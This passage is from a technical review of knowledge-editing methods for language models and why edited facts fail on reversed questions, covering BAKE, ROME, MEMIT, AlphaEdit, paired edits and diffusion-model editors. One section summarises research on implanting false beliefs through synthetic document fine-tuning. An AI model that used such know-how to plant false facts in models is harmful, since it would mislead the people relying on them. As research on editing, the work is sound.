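RECT limits how much an edit may change the weights. GRACE keeps edits in a separate list of stored hidden states, and WISE keeps them in a separate block of memory weights. GRACE and WISE protect neighbouring facts almost perfectly and do not use ROME's formula, yet they also fail on at least 96 per cent of the open reverse questions. The results for GPT-J are similar, with WISE scoring 4.72 per cent, ROME 2.76 per cent and in-context editing 35.83 per cent. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, but without AlphaEdit. They conclude that most editors do very badly on reverse questions.

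An edit could score near zero even if it had made "Paris" much more likely, as long as "London" remained slightly more likely. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the average log probabilities of the old and new answers to the reverse questions. The 2023 version gives the gap in ordinary probabilities. Before editing, Llama-2 gave the old answer 34.00 percentage points more probability than the new one on average. The gap was 33.86 points after a ROME edit and 34.20 after a MEMIT edit, so these edits hardly affected the model's answers to the reverse questions. In GPT-J, ROME narrowed the gap somewhat, from 19.58 to 16.54 points.

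The 2026 version also tests concepts. It converts 902 examples from an existing dataset in which the edit replaces a concept's definition with a different description, and it scores them by judgment only. On Llama-3 8B, ROME installed 98.08 per cent of the new definitions, but the edited model answered "yes" to only 36.58 per cent of the reversed statements. The rate of "yes" answers was 11.23 per cent after fine-tuning, 34.17 after MEMIT and 41.39 after RECT. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the abstract and distributed way in which models store concepts. But the scores for ordinary facts are nearly as low. On Llama-2 7B, for example, ROME's judgment score is 35.21 for concepts and 41.06 for facts, so the low scores for concepts may not need a separate explanation.

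### Putting the edit in the prompt

IKE takes the worked examples in its prompt from other edits. The code for *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, picks the 32 edits most similar to the one being made. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of examples. A "copy" example repeats a new fact, an "update" example rephrases it, and a "retain" example concerns a similar fact that should not change.

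Putting the statement in the prompt raised Llama-3 8B's score on open reverse questions to 51.78 per cent, nearly 60 times AlphaEdit's. Attention at the end of the question can then retrieve "Paris" from the statement, without a separate entry under "England".

GPT-3, though, reversed at least 96 per cent of the invented facts that Berglund and colleagues put in its prompt, while IKE manages about half. This is probably because GPT-3 had learned nothing about the invented people, whereas Llama-3 had already learned that London is the capital of England. IKE's examples may also make the reverse answer less likely. None of the three kinds shows a fact being reversed, and the "retain" examples teach the model to keep its old answer when a question is about some other subject, as a question about England's capital seems to be.

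In-context editing also does well outside BAKE. Cohen and colleagues found that a simple version of it beat the weight editors on their tests of related facts, such as the effects of Prince having a new sibling. But someone has to put the fact in the prompt again for every conversation, prompts have limited room, and Xu and colleagues warn that the method may lead to hallucinations. In-context editing also changed more neighbouring facts than GRACE or WISE did.

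When Xu and colleagues used in-context editing on models whose weights had already been edited, performance dropped. This may be because the prompt names Paris, which triggers the weight edit and makes the model more likely to answer "England" when the right answer is "Paris". They still consider such combinations promising, but this experiment gives little support for that.

### What a "yes" is worth

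Most locate-then-edit and memory methods score 30 to 44 per cent on the judgment questions, but these scores may not show that edited models know anything about the reverse fact. The question "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains "Paris", so the edit can take effect as it does in a forward question. The value it returns favours "England", which is also in the question. A model that says "yes" may therefore have checked only the forward fact. Multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse have the same weakness.

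An edited model may also have become more likely to say "yes" to any question. The right answer to every judgment question in BAKE is "yes", and the filter keeps only edits for which the model said "no" before editing, so any change that makes the model say "yes" more often raises the score. BAKE has no judgment questions whose answer should stay "no", such as whether the capital of England is Madrid. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) criticises tests of editing in general for lacking such negative cases.

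In the 2023 version, a small change in the model's probabilities was enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". The unedited Llama-2 preferred "no" by an average of only 0.32 percentage points, and GPT-2 XL by 0.04. The filter had removed every case where "yes" was ahead, so these small averages mean that the margin was usually small. Results for KN, an editor that changes individual neurons, show how the score can mislead. On Llama-2, KN made the new object more likely than the old one in only 46.57 per cent of forward tests, but it still got "yes" on 36.67 per cent of the judgments.

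This does not mean that language models generally lean towards "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five chat models questions about legal texts with two possible answers, then rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 per cent. For four of the five models, "no" also became more common when the question was "Do you disagree...?", where "no" means agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", and suggests that calibration, which corrects for a model's prior preference, can often remove the lean. BAKE's filter already excludes edits where the unedited model says "yes", so control questions put to the edited model are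 needed to show whether the edit itself changes the lean.

Judgment scores can also be too low. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reports that every editor it tested did much worse when the model had to say whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. One of its example statements, that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, names the edited subject. An edit makes the model more likely to produce the word "English", which helps little when the answer has to be "true". The odd grammar of BAKE's "Whether..." questions probably lowers the score too. Because some effects raise the judgment score and others lower it, it is weak evidence about reversal.

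### Two ways to count a reverse answer

Ma, Gu and colleagues counted an open reverse answer as right if the model gave "Paris" a higher probability than "London", as CounterFact does for forward questions. The 2026 version is stricter and requires "Paris" to be the model's top answer.

The first rule rewards editors for damaging the model. In GPT-J, KN scored 41.08 per cent on open reverse questions in the 2023 version, while no other editor scored above 3 per cent. KN hardly worked on forward questions, where it scored 38.99 per cent, but it shrank the average gap between the old and new answers from 19.58 points to 3.43. When the gap between London and Paris is that small, the model will rank Paris higher fairly often by accident. The 2026 version leaves KN out.

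Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. An answer that ranks first has also beaten the old one, so the same edited model can never score higher under the second rule than under the first. But ROME's reverse score on Llama-2 rose from 0.26 in 2023 to 0.32 in 2026, and MEMIT's score on paraphrases rose from 96.92 to 97.22. Something besides the rule must have changed, perhaps only the set of edits that passed the filter.

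### London is still the capital

The edit makes Paris the capital of England but leaves open whether London is still a capital too. The government may have moved to Paris, or England may now have two capitals, as some countries do. In the second case, "London" is still a correct answer to the reverse question.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of many possible worlds. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from some third country, and nobody can say exactly how likely a model should then be to call Obama American. Philosophers study how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, which they call belief revision, and they have no agreed solution to this problem. Edits make it harder by leaving out the context.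 A person who heard that Paris was now England's capital would want to know who said so and what had happened to London, but an editing method receives only a prompt and a new answer.

Hase and colleagues also point out that datasets treat relations as one-to-one when they are not. CounterFact accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13. BAKE tries to avoid this by sorting relations, but some of its open questions still have several right answers. One edit changes Hazel Hawke's spouse from Bob Hawke to Norodom Sihanouk, and the reverse question is whose spouse Sihanouk is, but he married several times. The test of neighbouring facts for the same edit uses Blanche d'Alpuget, who was also married to Bob Hawke, so BAKE's own data include a person with more than one spouse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* warns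 that if the forward fact does not support the reversed question, the test may reward a model for reversing facts when it shouldn't.

BAKE's open question leaves out the edited subject, as a reverse test should, but the edit does not determine its answer. The judgment question has a more definite answer, since Paris is a capital of England in either case, but it names the subject.

This objection is a reason not to expect a perfect score, but it can hardly account for a score of 0.88 per cent. Llama-3 answered "Paris" about half the time when the same statement was in its prompt. IKE's examples encourage the model to use the new fact, so this isn't a neutral reading of the statement, but it shows that "Paris" is a natural answer. The objection also can't explain why the gap in probability barely moved in Llama-2. If the edited model had treated England as possibly having two capitals, "Paris"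 should have gained some probability.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that removes most of the ambiguity by adding a second edit. The first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques. The second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Together they imply that Marie is no longer married to Jacques, so the model should give "Jacques" a higher probability as the husband of Maurice than as the husband of Marie. Li and colleagues score this in two ways, and the one that relies on the implied fact is harder.

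| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.20 | 4.16 |
| MEND | 15.32 | 6.40 |
| ROME | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 2.08 | 0.00 |

The table gives the percentage of edit pairs that pass. ROME never passes, even though the second edit specifies what happened to the old wife. ROME writes the second edit at "Jacques", so the first edit still works at "Marie". The failure on reverse questions therefore does not depend on the ambiguity in BAKE.

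### Working out the right answer before testing

Hase and colleagues suggest a way to say exactly what a model should believe after an edit. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about an imaginary world based on Wikidata, in which some properties depend on others. A person's place of education, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a small transformer on this corpus, and they gave the same data to a Bayesian model, which works out probabilities by counting. If there are $K$ possible objects for a subject and relation, and the data mention object $o$ a total of $n_o$ times out of $N$, the Bayesian model gives it the probability

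$$p(o) = \frac{1 + n_o}{K + N}$$

An edit counts as $n$ more mentions of the new object, where $n$ represents the strength of the evidence. When one property depends on another, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values of the property it depends on. The edited transformer should give the same probabilities as the Bayesian model.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP layers. The edit succeeded on the edited prompt every time. But when it should also have changed a second fact about the same subject, such as the person's occupation, the transformer gave the Bayesian model's answer 1 per cent of the time. Its average error on the probabilities of those second facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The transformer was small and poor at logic even before editing, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

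Their tests did not include reverse questions, but the same counting would apply to them. Suppose that there are 100 possible capitals and the data mention London as England's capital 90 times. If the edit counts as 1,000 mentions of Paris, and a country can have only one capital, the right probabilities are

$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{1 + 1000}{100 + 1090} \approx 0.84, \qquad p(\text{London}) = \frac{1 + 90}{100 + 1090} \approx 0.08$$

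If the edit counts as only 10 mentions, Paris gets 0.055 and London gets 0.455, so London is still the better answer. These numbers are invented, but the right reverse answer depends on how much weight the edit should carry and whether England can have two capitals, and BAKE leaves both open.

A fair test could settle both in advance by stating in the edit that Paris has replaced London, or by using an invented country that has no earlier capital for the model to remember. Hase and colleagues also propose testing with true facts that became known only after a model's training ended, because nearly all benchmarks replace a true answer with a false one and so show little about how well editing methods correct mistakes. For reverse questions, this would work best with relations that really are one-to-one. The score could then measure how far the probability of the right answer moved towards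 the value it should have, and control questions with the answer "no" would show whether the edited model had started to answer "yes" to everything.

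## Editing both directions in left-to-right models: BIRD and paired edits

Ma, Gu and colleagues introduced the editor BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship moDeling) in the same 2023 paper as BAKE. BIRD follows ROME's procedure but searches for a new value that fits the fact in both directions. It barely changes the scores on reverse questions, possibly because of ROME's update formula. Two alternatives are to make a second edit at the object or to train the model on text that states the fact both ways.

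### The object as subject plus relation

BIRD assumes that the vectors a model forms for the three parts of a fact roughly add up:

$$s + r \approx o, \qquad o + r^{-1} \approx s$$

In BAKE's main example, after the edit, the vector for Paris plus the vector for "capital of" should be close to the vector for England, and the vector for England plus the vector for the inverse relation should be close to the vector for Paris. TransE, a 2013 method for representing databases of facts, uses the same assumption.

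The assumption is convenient but crude. Adding the two formulas gives $r + r^{-1} \approx 0$, so every inverse relation must be roughly the opposite of the original. Marriage is its own inverse, which forces its vector towards zero and gives both spouses nearly the same vector. A similar problem arises when many subjects share an object. If the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both located in Paris, the first formula gives them nearly the same vector.

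ROME searches for a value that makes the new object probable and leaves the subject's general description alone. BIRD adds four terms to that search. Write $d(x, y)$ for the distance between two vectors, $o$ for the old object (France) and $o^*$ for the new one (England). The search tries to make two distances smaller,

$$d(s + r,\; o^*) \quad \text{and} \quad d(o^* + r^{-1},\; s)$$

and two distances larger,

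$$d(s + r,\; o) \quad \text{and} \quad d(o + r^{-1},\; s)$$

In both directions, the first pair of terms draws Paris and England together, and the second pushes Paris and France apart. Two weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set how much the added terms count relative to ROME's objective.

On Llama-2 7B, BIRD raised the share of "yes" answers to BAKE's judgment questions from ROME's 40.78 per cent to 42.72. The score on the open reverse questions rose from 0.26 to 0.28 per cent. BAKE has at most 4,694 edits with an open question, so this gain is about one more right answer. On GPT-2 XL, the open-question score fell from 3.44 to 2.91 per cent. These results use the lenient 2023 scoring rule.

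The 2026 version of the paper drops BIRD. Xu and colleagues instead list a more efficient bidirectional editor as a task for future research.

### A better value behind the same key

The following explanation is an inference from the algebra, not something that Ma, Gu and colleagues measured. BIRD still reads its key at the last subject token and still writes the value with ROME's update. For any key $k$, the edited matrix therefore returns

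$$W'k = Wk + a(k)\,(v_{\text{BIRD}} - Wk_*)$$

where $a(k)$ is the same trigger strength as in ROME. The four added terms change $v_{\text{BIRD}}$ and nothing else. The question "What is the capital of England?" contains no token with a key near that of Paris, so $a(k)$ is close to zero at every position, and the model hardly receives the improved value.

Some invented numbers show how large a value would have to be to make up for a weak trigger. In the worked example on the Eiffel Tower, the key at "Rome" had a trigger strength of about 0.12. Suppose values had a fourth entry, for the words "Eiffel Tower", and BIRD added $u$ to it. The layer would then add $0.12u$ to that entry at "Rome", so $u$ would have to be about 25 to favour the tower by 3 points there, as strongly as the edited value favours Rome. Every sentence that named the tower would then get a 25-point push towards repeating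 its name.

The small gain on judgment questions fits this account, because those questions name Paris and the open ones don't.

BIRD also doesn't weaken the fact that competes with the new answer. The old answer to the open question is "London", because the model has learned that London is the capital of England. BIRD's last two terms push Paris away from France, and no term involves London. Even if the model received the new value at "England", that value would still have to outweigh the unedited fact about London.

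### A second edit at the object

If the model answers the reverse question from an entry stored under the object, the direct remedy is a second edit that changes that entry, a remedy Meng and colleagues mention.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a ROME edit makes Geoffrey Chaucer the author of *The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton*, a Sherlock Holmes story. The edited model gives the story's title when asked what Chaucer wrote, but names Arthur Conan Doyle when asked who wrote the story. The forward edit took its key from "Chaucer". A second, reverse edit would start from the prompt "The author of *The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton* is", take its key from the end of the title, and search for a value that makes the model answer "Geoffrey Chaucer".

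From the editor's point of view, the reverse edit is an ordinary edit whose subject happens to be the old object. It should therefore work about as well as ordinary edits do, and ROME gets 98.69 per cent of BAKE's forward edits right on Llama-3 8B. The two edits should also leave each other mostly alone. If $k_1$ is the key at "Chaucer" and $k_2$ the key at the title, with new values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then after both edits the matrix returns $v_2$ for $k_2$ exactly, and for $k_1$ it returns

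$$v_1 + a_2(k_1)\,(v_2 - W_1k_2)$$

where $W_1$ is the matrix after the first edit and $a_2$ is the trigger strength of the second. Different names usually have nearly perpendicular keys, so $a_2(k_1)$ is close to zero and Chaucer keeps his new value. The test by Li and colleagues with Marie and Jacques points the same way. ROME's second edit left the first in force, which was a fault there but is what a pair of edits needs.

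No one appears to have published a test of such paired edits in a left-to-right model. The nearest experiment is by Guo and colleagues, who install a forward and a reverse key together in diffusion models. Their argument that a left-to-right model forms no usable state on the object's side, and so cannot hold a reverse association natively, is true of a single statement. In "Chaucer is the author of *The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton*", the title comes last, so the model has nothing to look up from it. In "*The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton* was written by", the title comes first, and the model looks it up like any other subject. The obstacle is that one statement supplies only one of the two keys, so somebody has to write a second statement to supply the other.

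BAKE would make the missing experiment easy to run, because a researcher could make the reverse edit with one of its inverse templates and test it with another. A fair test would also need questions about the object's other facts, which the reverse edit is most likely to damage.

### What the reverse edit would disturb

A reverse edit would probably disturb other facts about the object, just as the Marco Reus edit disturbed other facts about him. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with MEMIT. After single edits, GPT-2 XL passed 61.3 per cent of the tests on the subject's other relations with MEMIT and 41.1 per cent with ROME. After the edit to the Holmes story, the prompt "The detective in *The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton* is" might well produce "Chaucer", since the answer is also a person's name. The edit might also affect prompts about Milverton, a character in the story,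 because the key at the end of his name probably resembles the key at the end of the title.

A reverse edit could easily do more damage than the forward edit, because objects are often things people ask about constantly. A reverse edit that makes Paris the capital of England has to be written at "England". It would send the same value into questions about England's language, currency and football team, and into any text that mentions the country in passing.

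AlphaEdit might protect those facts, but perhaps by blocking the edit. If "England" or similar names are common in the sample of facts that its projection protects, the projection may remove most of the key. The edited key receives $q/(1+q)$ of the shift, where $q = k_*^{\top}Pk_*$, so if $q = 0.25$, only a fifth of the edit takes effect.

Two edits might also trigger each other. The forward edit makes the model write the story's title after Chaucer's name, and the title is the key of the reverse edit, which favours "Geoffrey Chaucer". Wang and colleagues found that edited names already attract too much attention, so text about either name might start alternating between the two. Nobody has checked whether this happens.

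### Many monuments, one city

The story has only one author, so its reverse question has one right answer. A many-to-one relation is harder because many subjects share an object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the reverse prompt "A famous landmark in Rome is" should allow the tower as well as "the Colosseum". But ROME's search maximizes the probability of a single target answer, so a reverse edit at "Rome" would crowd out the existing right answers.

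Further edits to the same city would make matters worse. Each reverse edit at "Rome" uses the same key, or nearly so, just as two edits to LeBron James do. If ROME makes them in turn, the last replaces the others. If MEMIT makes $n$ of them in one batch, the formula for two edits with one key extends to

$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1 + nq}\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n)$$

where $r_i$ is the shift that the $i$-th edit needs and $q = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$. With $q = 4.25$, as before, and ten monuments moved to Rome, each gets about a tenth of its shift. Searching for one value that fits all ten reverse facts, as MEMIT-Merge does for facts about one subject, would avoid the averaging, but every new monument would mean repeating the search with the whole list.

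For many-to-one relations, it may make more sense to install only what the forward fact implies. The model should accept that the tower is in Rome when asked, and should include it among the city's landmarks. For a similar reason, BAKE tests these relations only with judgment questions.

### Training on the reversed statement

Training on text does not require choosing a key. It changes whatever weights help to predict the text, so if the text includes the reverse statement, the model also learns to answer the reverse question. Fine-tuning on the forward statement alone does not teach this, as its scores on BAKE showed.

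A language model can write the reverse statements, because it can reverse a statement that appears in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Their "local" prompt gives the model a single sentence and asks for everything that follows from it, with an example that turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips" and other rewordings. Their "global" prompt includes the whole training set and asks for consequences that link one document to the rest. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original text and the additions together.

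One test used the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. In the 3,600 training examples, the name always came before the description for one group of people, while another group appeared in both orders. The test gave the model a description from the first group and compared the probabilities the model assigned to four names. Lampinen and colleagues did not show the model the four options, which avoids the weakness of ordinary multiple-choice tests.

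Plain fine-tuning scored near zero, which is worse than guessing. The model had learned to produce the names of the second group after a description, and it preferred those names regardless of the description. With the whole training set in its prompt, the unmodified model scored close to the maximum. Fine-tuning with the model-written additions did about as well and needed no training data in the prompt at test time.

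Lampinen and colleagues also made up 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Putting the text in the prompt helped less here, possibly because the model handles long passages of nonsense words badly, but the additions again helped a lot. In a larger set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals. The articles described each category in several ways, so the model could sometimes infer the reverse fact from other statements, which it can't do when an edit adds only a single fact.

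The model learned more from the additions when each sentence was a separate training example than when several appeared in one document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a sentence if the text before it already makes it predictable. For example, when a reversed statement directly follows the original, the model can copy the name from the line above. This agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues, who found that a model learned nothing about the reverse when it never had to work out the missing name.

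The training text stated the reverse fact outright, so these results don't show that a model trained on "A is B" has learned to infer "B is A". The method uses training to store both directions, whereas a paired edit would calculate the weight changes directly. The task is also easier than editing because the invented people had no earlier facts to displace. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models and no weight editor.

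### Synthetic documents and AlphaEdit

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model on text with editing its weights directly, using facts that contradict what the model knows. Its training method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts from a several-paragraph description of a world where the false fact is true. A language model then plans and writes thousands of documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revises each once. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the target model on the mixture.

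They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022) and others absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For comparison, they put the fact in a persuasive prompt or edited the model with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit needs triples, so they split each description into single-sentence claims and had a language model rewrite the claims as triples. One such edit changes the best temperature for baking a cake from 350 to 450 degrees Fahrenheit.

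The tests went beyond recalling the fact. For the false fact about the cake, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models trained on documents and models given the prompt used the false fact in most of these tasks, except when the fact was absurd. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest. When a second model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually defended it.

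Slocum and colleagues found AlphaEdit hard to use on such facts because its key also reflects the words before the subject. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and a longer one gives a key that mostly represents the added context. Making more edits with different wordings did not consistently help. The edits may also have interfered with each other, since many claims about cakes share a subject and therefore a key, but the experiment did not separate this from the other problems.

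The comparison favours documents in some respects. AlphaEdit's designers built it for single triples, and a set of triples can't be expected to convey a story. The documents also spell out many consequences of the false fact, so some test questions may be close to what the model read in training. But the documents' variety also helped the model use the fact more widely, which matters for edits in general. When Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of 40,000 varied documents, the model still did well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that only touched on the fact.

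The contrast is sharper when the model reasons. Gao and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits to Qwen3-32B often failed once the model reasoned before answering. Slocum and colleagues used documents to implant six false facts in the same model, then told it to question what it knew and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. More reasoning did not consistently weaken its belief in those facts. The two studies used different facts and scoring, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

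The low rank of ROME's update is probably not what makes its edits shallow. Slocum and colleagues normally fine-tuned with rank-64 adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's matrices. Rank-one adapters did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted facts strongly after ten. Like ROME, a rank-one adapter changes a matrix by a rank-one update, but that update is shaped by thousands of different texts instead of one key. Fine-tuning also usually changes many matrices at once.

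Models needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to learn a fact. The full set of 40,000 came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. By comparison, a ROME edit takes seconds. The trained models also brought up the false fact where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and starting each document with a fixed tag, which the training loss ignored, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

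None of these tests was a reverse question in BAKE's sense. Varied documents about a false fact will probably mention its subject and object in both orders, so a model trained on them should be better than an edited one at recalling the subject from the object. If that is the only aim, though, the results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a few reversed sentences per fact might be enough. Comparing training on those sentences with a paired edit, using the same facts and model, would show whether the extra training improves answers to reverse questions.

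## Editing both directions in diffusion language models

Editing a left-to-right model in both directions requires writing a second sentence that starts with the object. A masked diffusion language model needs only one sentence, because it can predict either end from the rest. Guo and colleagues built an editor that uses this ability in October 2026. It changes many of the reverse answers on BAKE, but only when it writes a separate key at the object.

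### Predicting hidden tokens from both sides

Masked diffusion training picks a mask rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 for each text and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$. The model has to predict all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones, and the loss counts only the hidden positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

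Attention runs in both directions, so the model can use words at the end of a sentence to predict a masked token at the start. To write an answer, it starts from a row of mask tokens after the prompt. At each step it predicts every masked position, fills in those it is most confident about, and leaves the rest for later steps.

Most work on editing diffusion language models uses LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. LLaDA-8B was trained from scratch as a diffusion model, while Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model.

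When masked training on "Alice's child is Bob" hides "Alice" and leaves "Bob" visible, the model has to predict Alice from Bob, which left-to-right training never requires. This is a reason to expect that a diffusion model might avoid the reversal curse entirely.

### Why one order helps with the other

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out a gap in this reasoning. When training hides "Alice", the model learns to predict a name that comes before Bob. To answer the reverse question "Bob's parent is", it has to predict a name that comes after Bob, and the loss on the original sentence doesn't reward that.

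The analysis uses a model with a single attention layer. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that the hidden position $i$ gives to position $j$, the score of a candidate answer $A$ is

$$z_A = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly the token $B$ supports the answer $A$. The entry $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever $B$ stands in the text. Position affects only the attention weights, as it does in models with rotary encoding, the usual method today, which rotates the vectors that determine attention. When training hides "Alice", the gradient for Bob's support is

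$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}} = -\alpha_{ij}\,\big(1 - p(\text{Alice})\big)$$

so a training step raises this entry, and it lowers Bob's support for every other name. The reverse question uses the same entry with a different attention weight.

An example with invented numbers shows why the transfer is partial. Suppose training raises Bob's support for Alice to 6, while 99 other names score 0. If the hidden position gives Bob an attention weight of 0.9 in the trained order, Alice scores 5.4 and has a probability of 69 per cent. If the weight is only 0.6 in the reverse order, Alice scores 3.6 and her probability falls to 27 per cent.

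Reverse accuracy thus depends on how much attention Bob still receives on the other side. For rotary encoding, the paper proves that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated, under an assumption about the vectors that it calls an idealisation. For ALiBi, an alternative that only adds a distance penalty to each score, the correlation is exactly 1.

To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences containing a lower-case letter, its capital, and filler tokens, with the lower-case letter always first. They then put the capital first and asked for the lower-case letter. With rotary encoding the diffusion model got 34 to 56 per cent right, depending on the length of the sequence, and a left-to-right model got none. Changing only the position encoding changed the result a great deal, although every version scored above 97 per cent in the trained order:

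| Sequence length | Learned absolute positions | Rotary | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11.5 | 43.1 | 99.8 |
| 20 tokens | 27.8 | 55.7 | 99.5 |

Learned absolute positions mix the position into the token's vector, so "Bob" no longer gives the same support in both places. The analysis predicts the ranking, but it doesn't cover everything a real reverse question needs. The letter sequences contain no relation words, and the theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

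### How much of the reversal curse remains

The same researchers fine-tuned full-size models on facts in one order and asked for exact answers in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. T-REx is a dataset of triples that pair an entity and a relation with a description.

| Training facts | LLaDA, forward | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, forward | Dream, reverse | Qwen2.5, forward | Qwen2.5, reverse |
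|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 89.9 | 0.5 |
| Child to parent | 87.7 | 43.7 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 89.0 | 1.4 |
| T-REx | 92.3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 35.0 | 89.8 | 2.3 |

Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5, so the two make a close comparison. The parents and children are real people, so a model may already have been able to answer some of the reverse questions. Llama-3.1 8B, another left-to-right model, got 15.9 per cent of them right in one direction.

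In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 parent–child facts in one order, then taught it to answer questions of the form "A's parent is whom?" It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.00 per cent of the time, but the reverse questions "Whose parent is B?" and "Who is B's child?" only 24.92 and 46.73 per cent of the time. It also scored only 24.45 per cent on "Whose child is A?", a forward question in different words. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from training on a single wording, and only some from the direction.

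The test by He and colleagues on companies and chief executives separates the two better. LLaDA scored 77.78 per cent on the reworded forward question but 0.35 and 0.29 per cent on the reverse questions, no better than a left-to-right model. The researchers attribute this to imbalance in the data. They tried to fix it by hiding whole names instead of fragments, adding 200 reversed facts, and training the model to fill in the inverse relation. This raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.73 to 49.83 per cent, but neither reverse score for companies rose above 3 per cent.

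### What the key contains

Guo and colleagues adapted causal tracing to find where LLaDA retrieves a fact. Their clean input hid only the object, and their corrupted input hid the subject as well. They restored internal states at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the answer's probability returned, on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

Restoring layers 0 to 8 at those tokens recovered 0.936. Restoring only attention in layer 0 recovered 0.238, and restoring only MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781. Restoring both recovered 0.943. No single MLP layer recovered more than about 0.03. Layers 18 to 25, which show a second peak, only pass the result on. When the researchers blocked those layers, restoring the early layers recovered 0.019. The answer moves to the hidden position in about layers 25 to 28 of 32.

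They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attending only to the words that express the relation preserved 84 per cent of that layer's effect, compared with 21 per cent when the tokens attended only to the rest of the subject's name and 3 per cent when they attended only to themselves. The margins of error are wide (about 20 points for the 84 per cent), but the order is clear. In LLaDA, layer 0 copies the relation's wording into the subject's tokens, and the MLP layers use that mixture to look up the fact.

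In a further experiment on Dream, Guo and colleagues confirmed that the mixture identifies the relation. They used the state at an entity's name, after the first layer, to pick the matching fact from four facts about that entity, and were correct 54.3 per cent of the time. When they removed what attention had copied from the relation words, accuracy fell to 27.1 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although they could still identify the entity from the state every time.

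If the input hides the subject and shows the object, the lookup uses the object's tokens instead, with the same burst of attention in layer 0. Dream shows much the same pattern as LLaDA, but its early attention is spread over more layers.

The key in a diffusion model therefore depends on the entity, the wording of the relation, and whether the entity is the subject or the object. In LLaDA, unlike in a left-to-right model, a question about Marco Reus's wife and one about his citizenship can have different keys, which could make edits more selective. The drawback is that rewording a question also changes the key.

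### Multi-View Edit

Guo and colleagues' editor, Multi-View Edit, turns one sentence into many partly hidden versions, called views. For the edit "Paris is the capital of England", the forward views hide "England", and the editor reads the key at "Paris". Fourteen of them leave the rest of the sentence unchanged or add a short phrase before or after it, such as "According to records". Six more also hide 40 or 70 per cent of the relation's tokens, chosen at random. The reverse views hide "Paris" and parts of the relation. The editor reads the key at "England", and the model has to predict "Paris".

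For each direction, the editor searches for one value that works in all the views. If $V$ is the set of views, $z$ the trial value, $z_0$ the value before the edit and $o^*$ the new object, the forward search minimises

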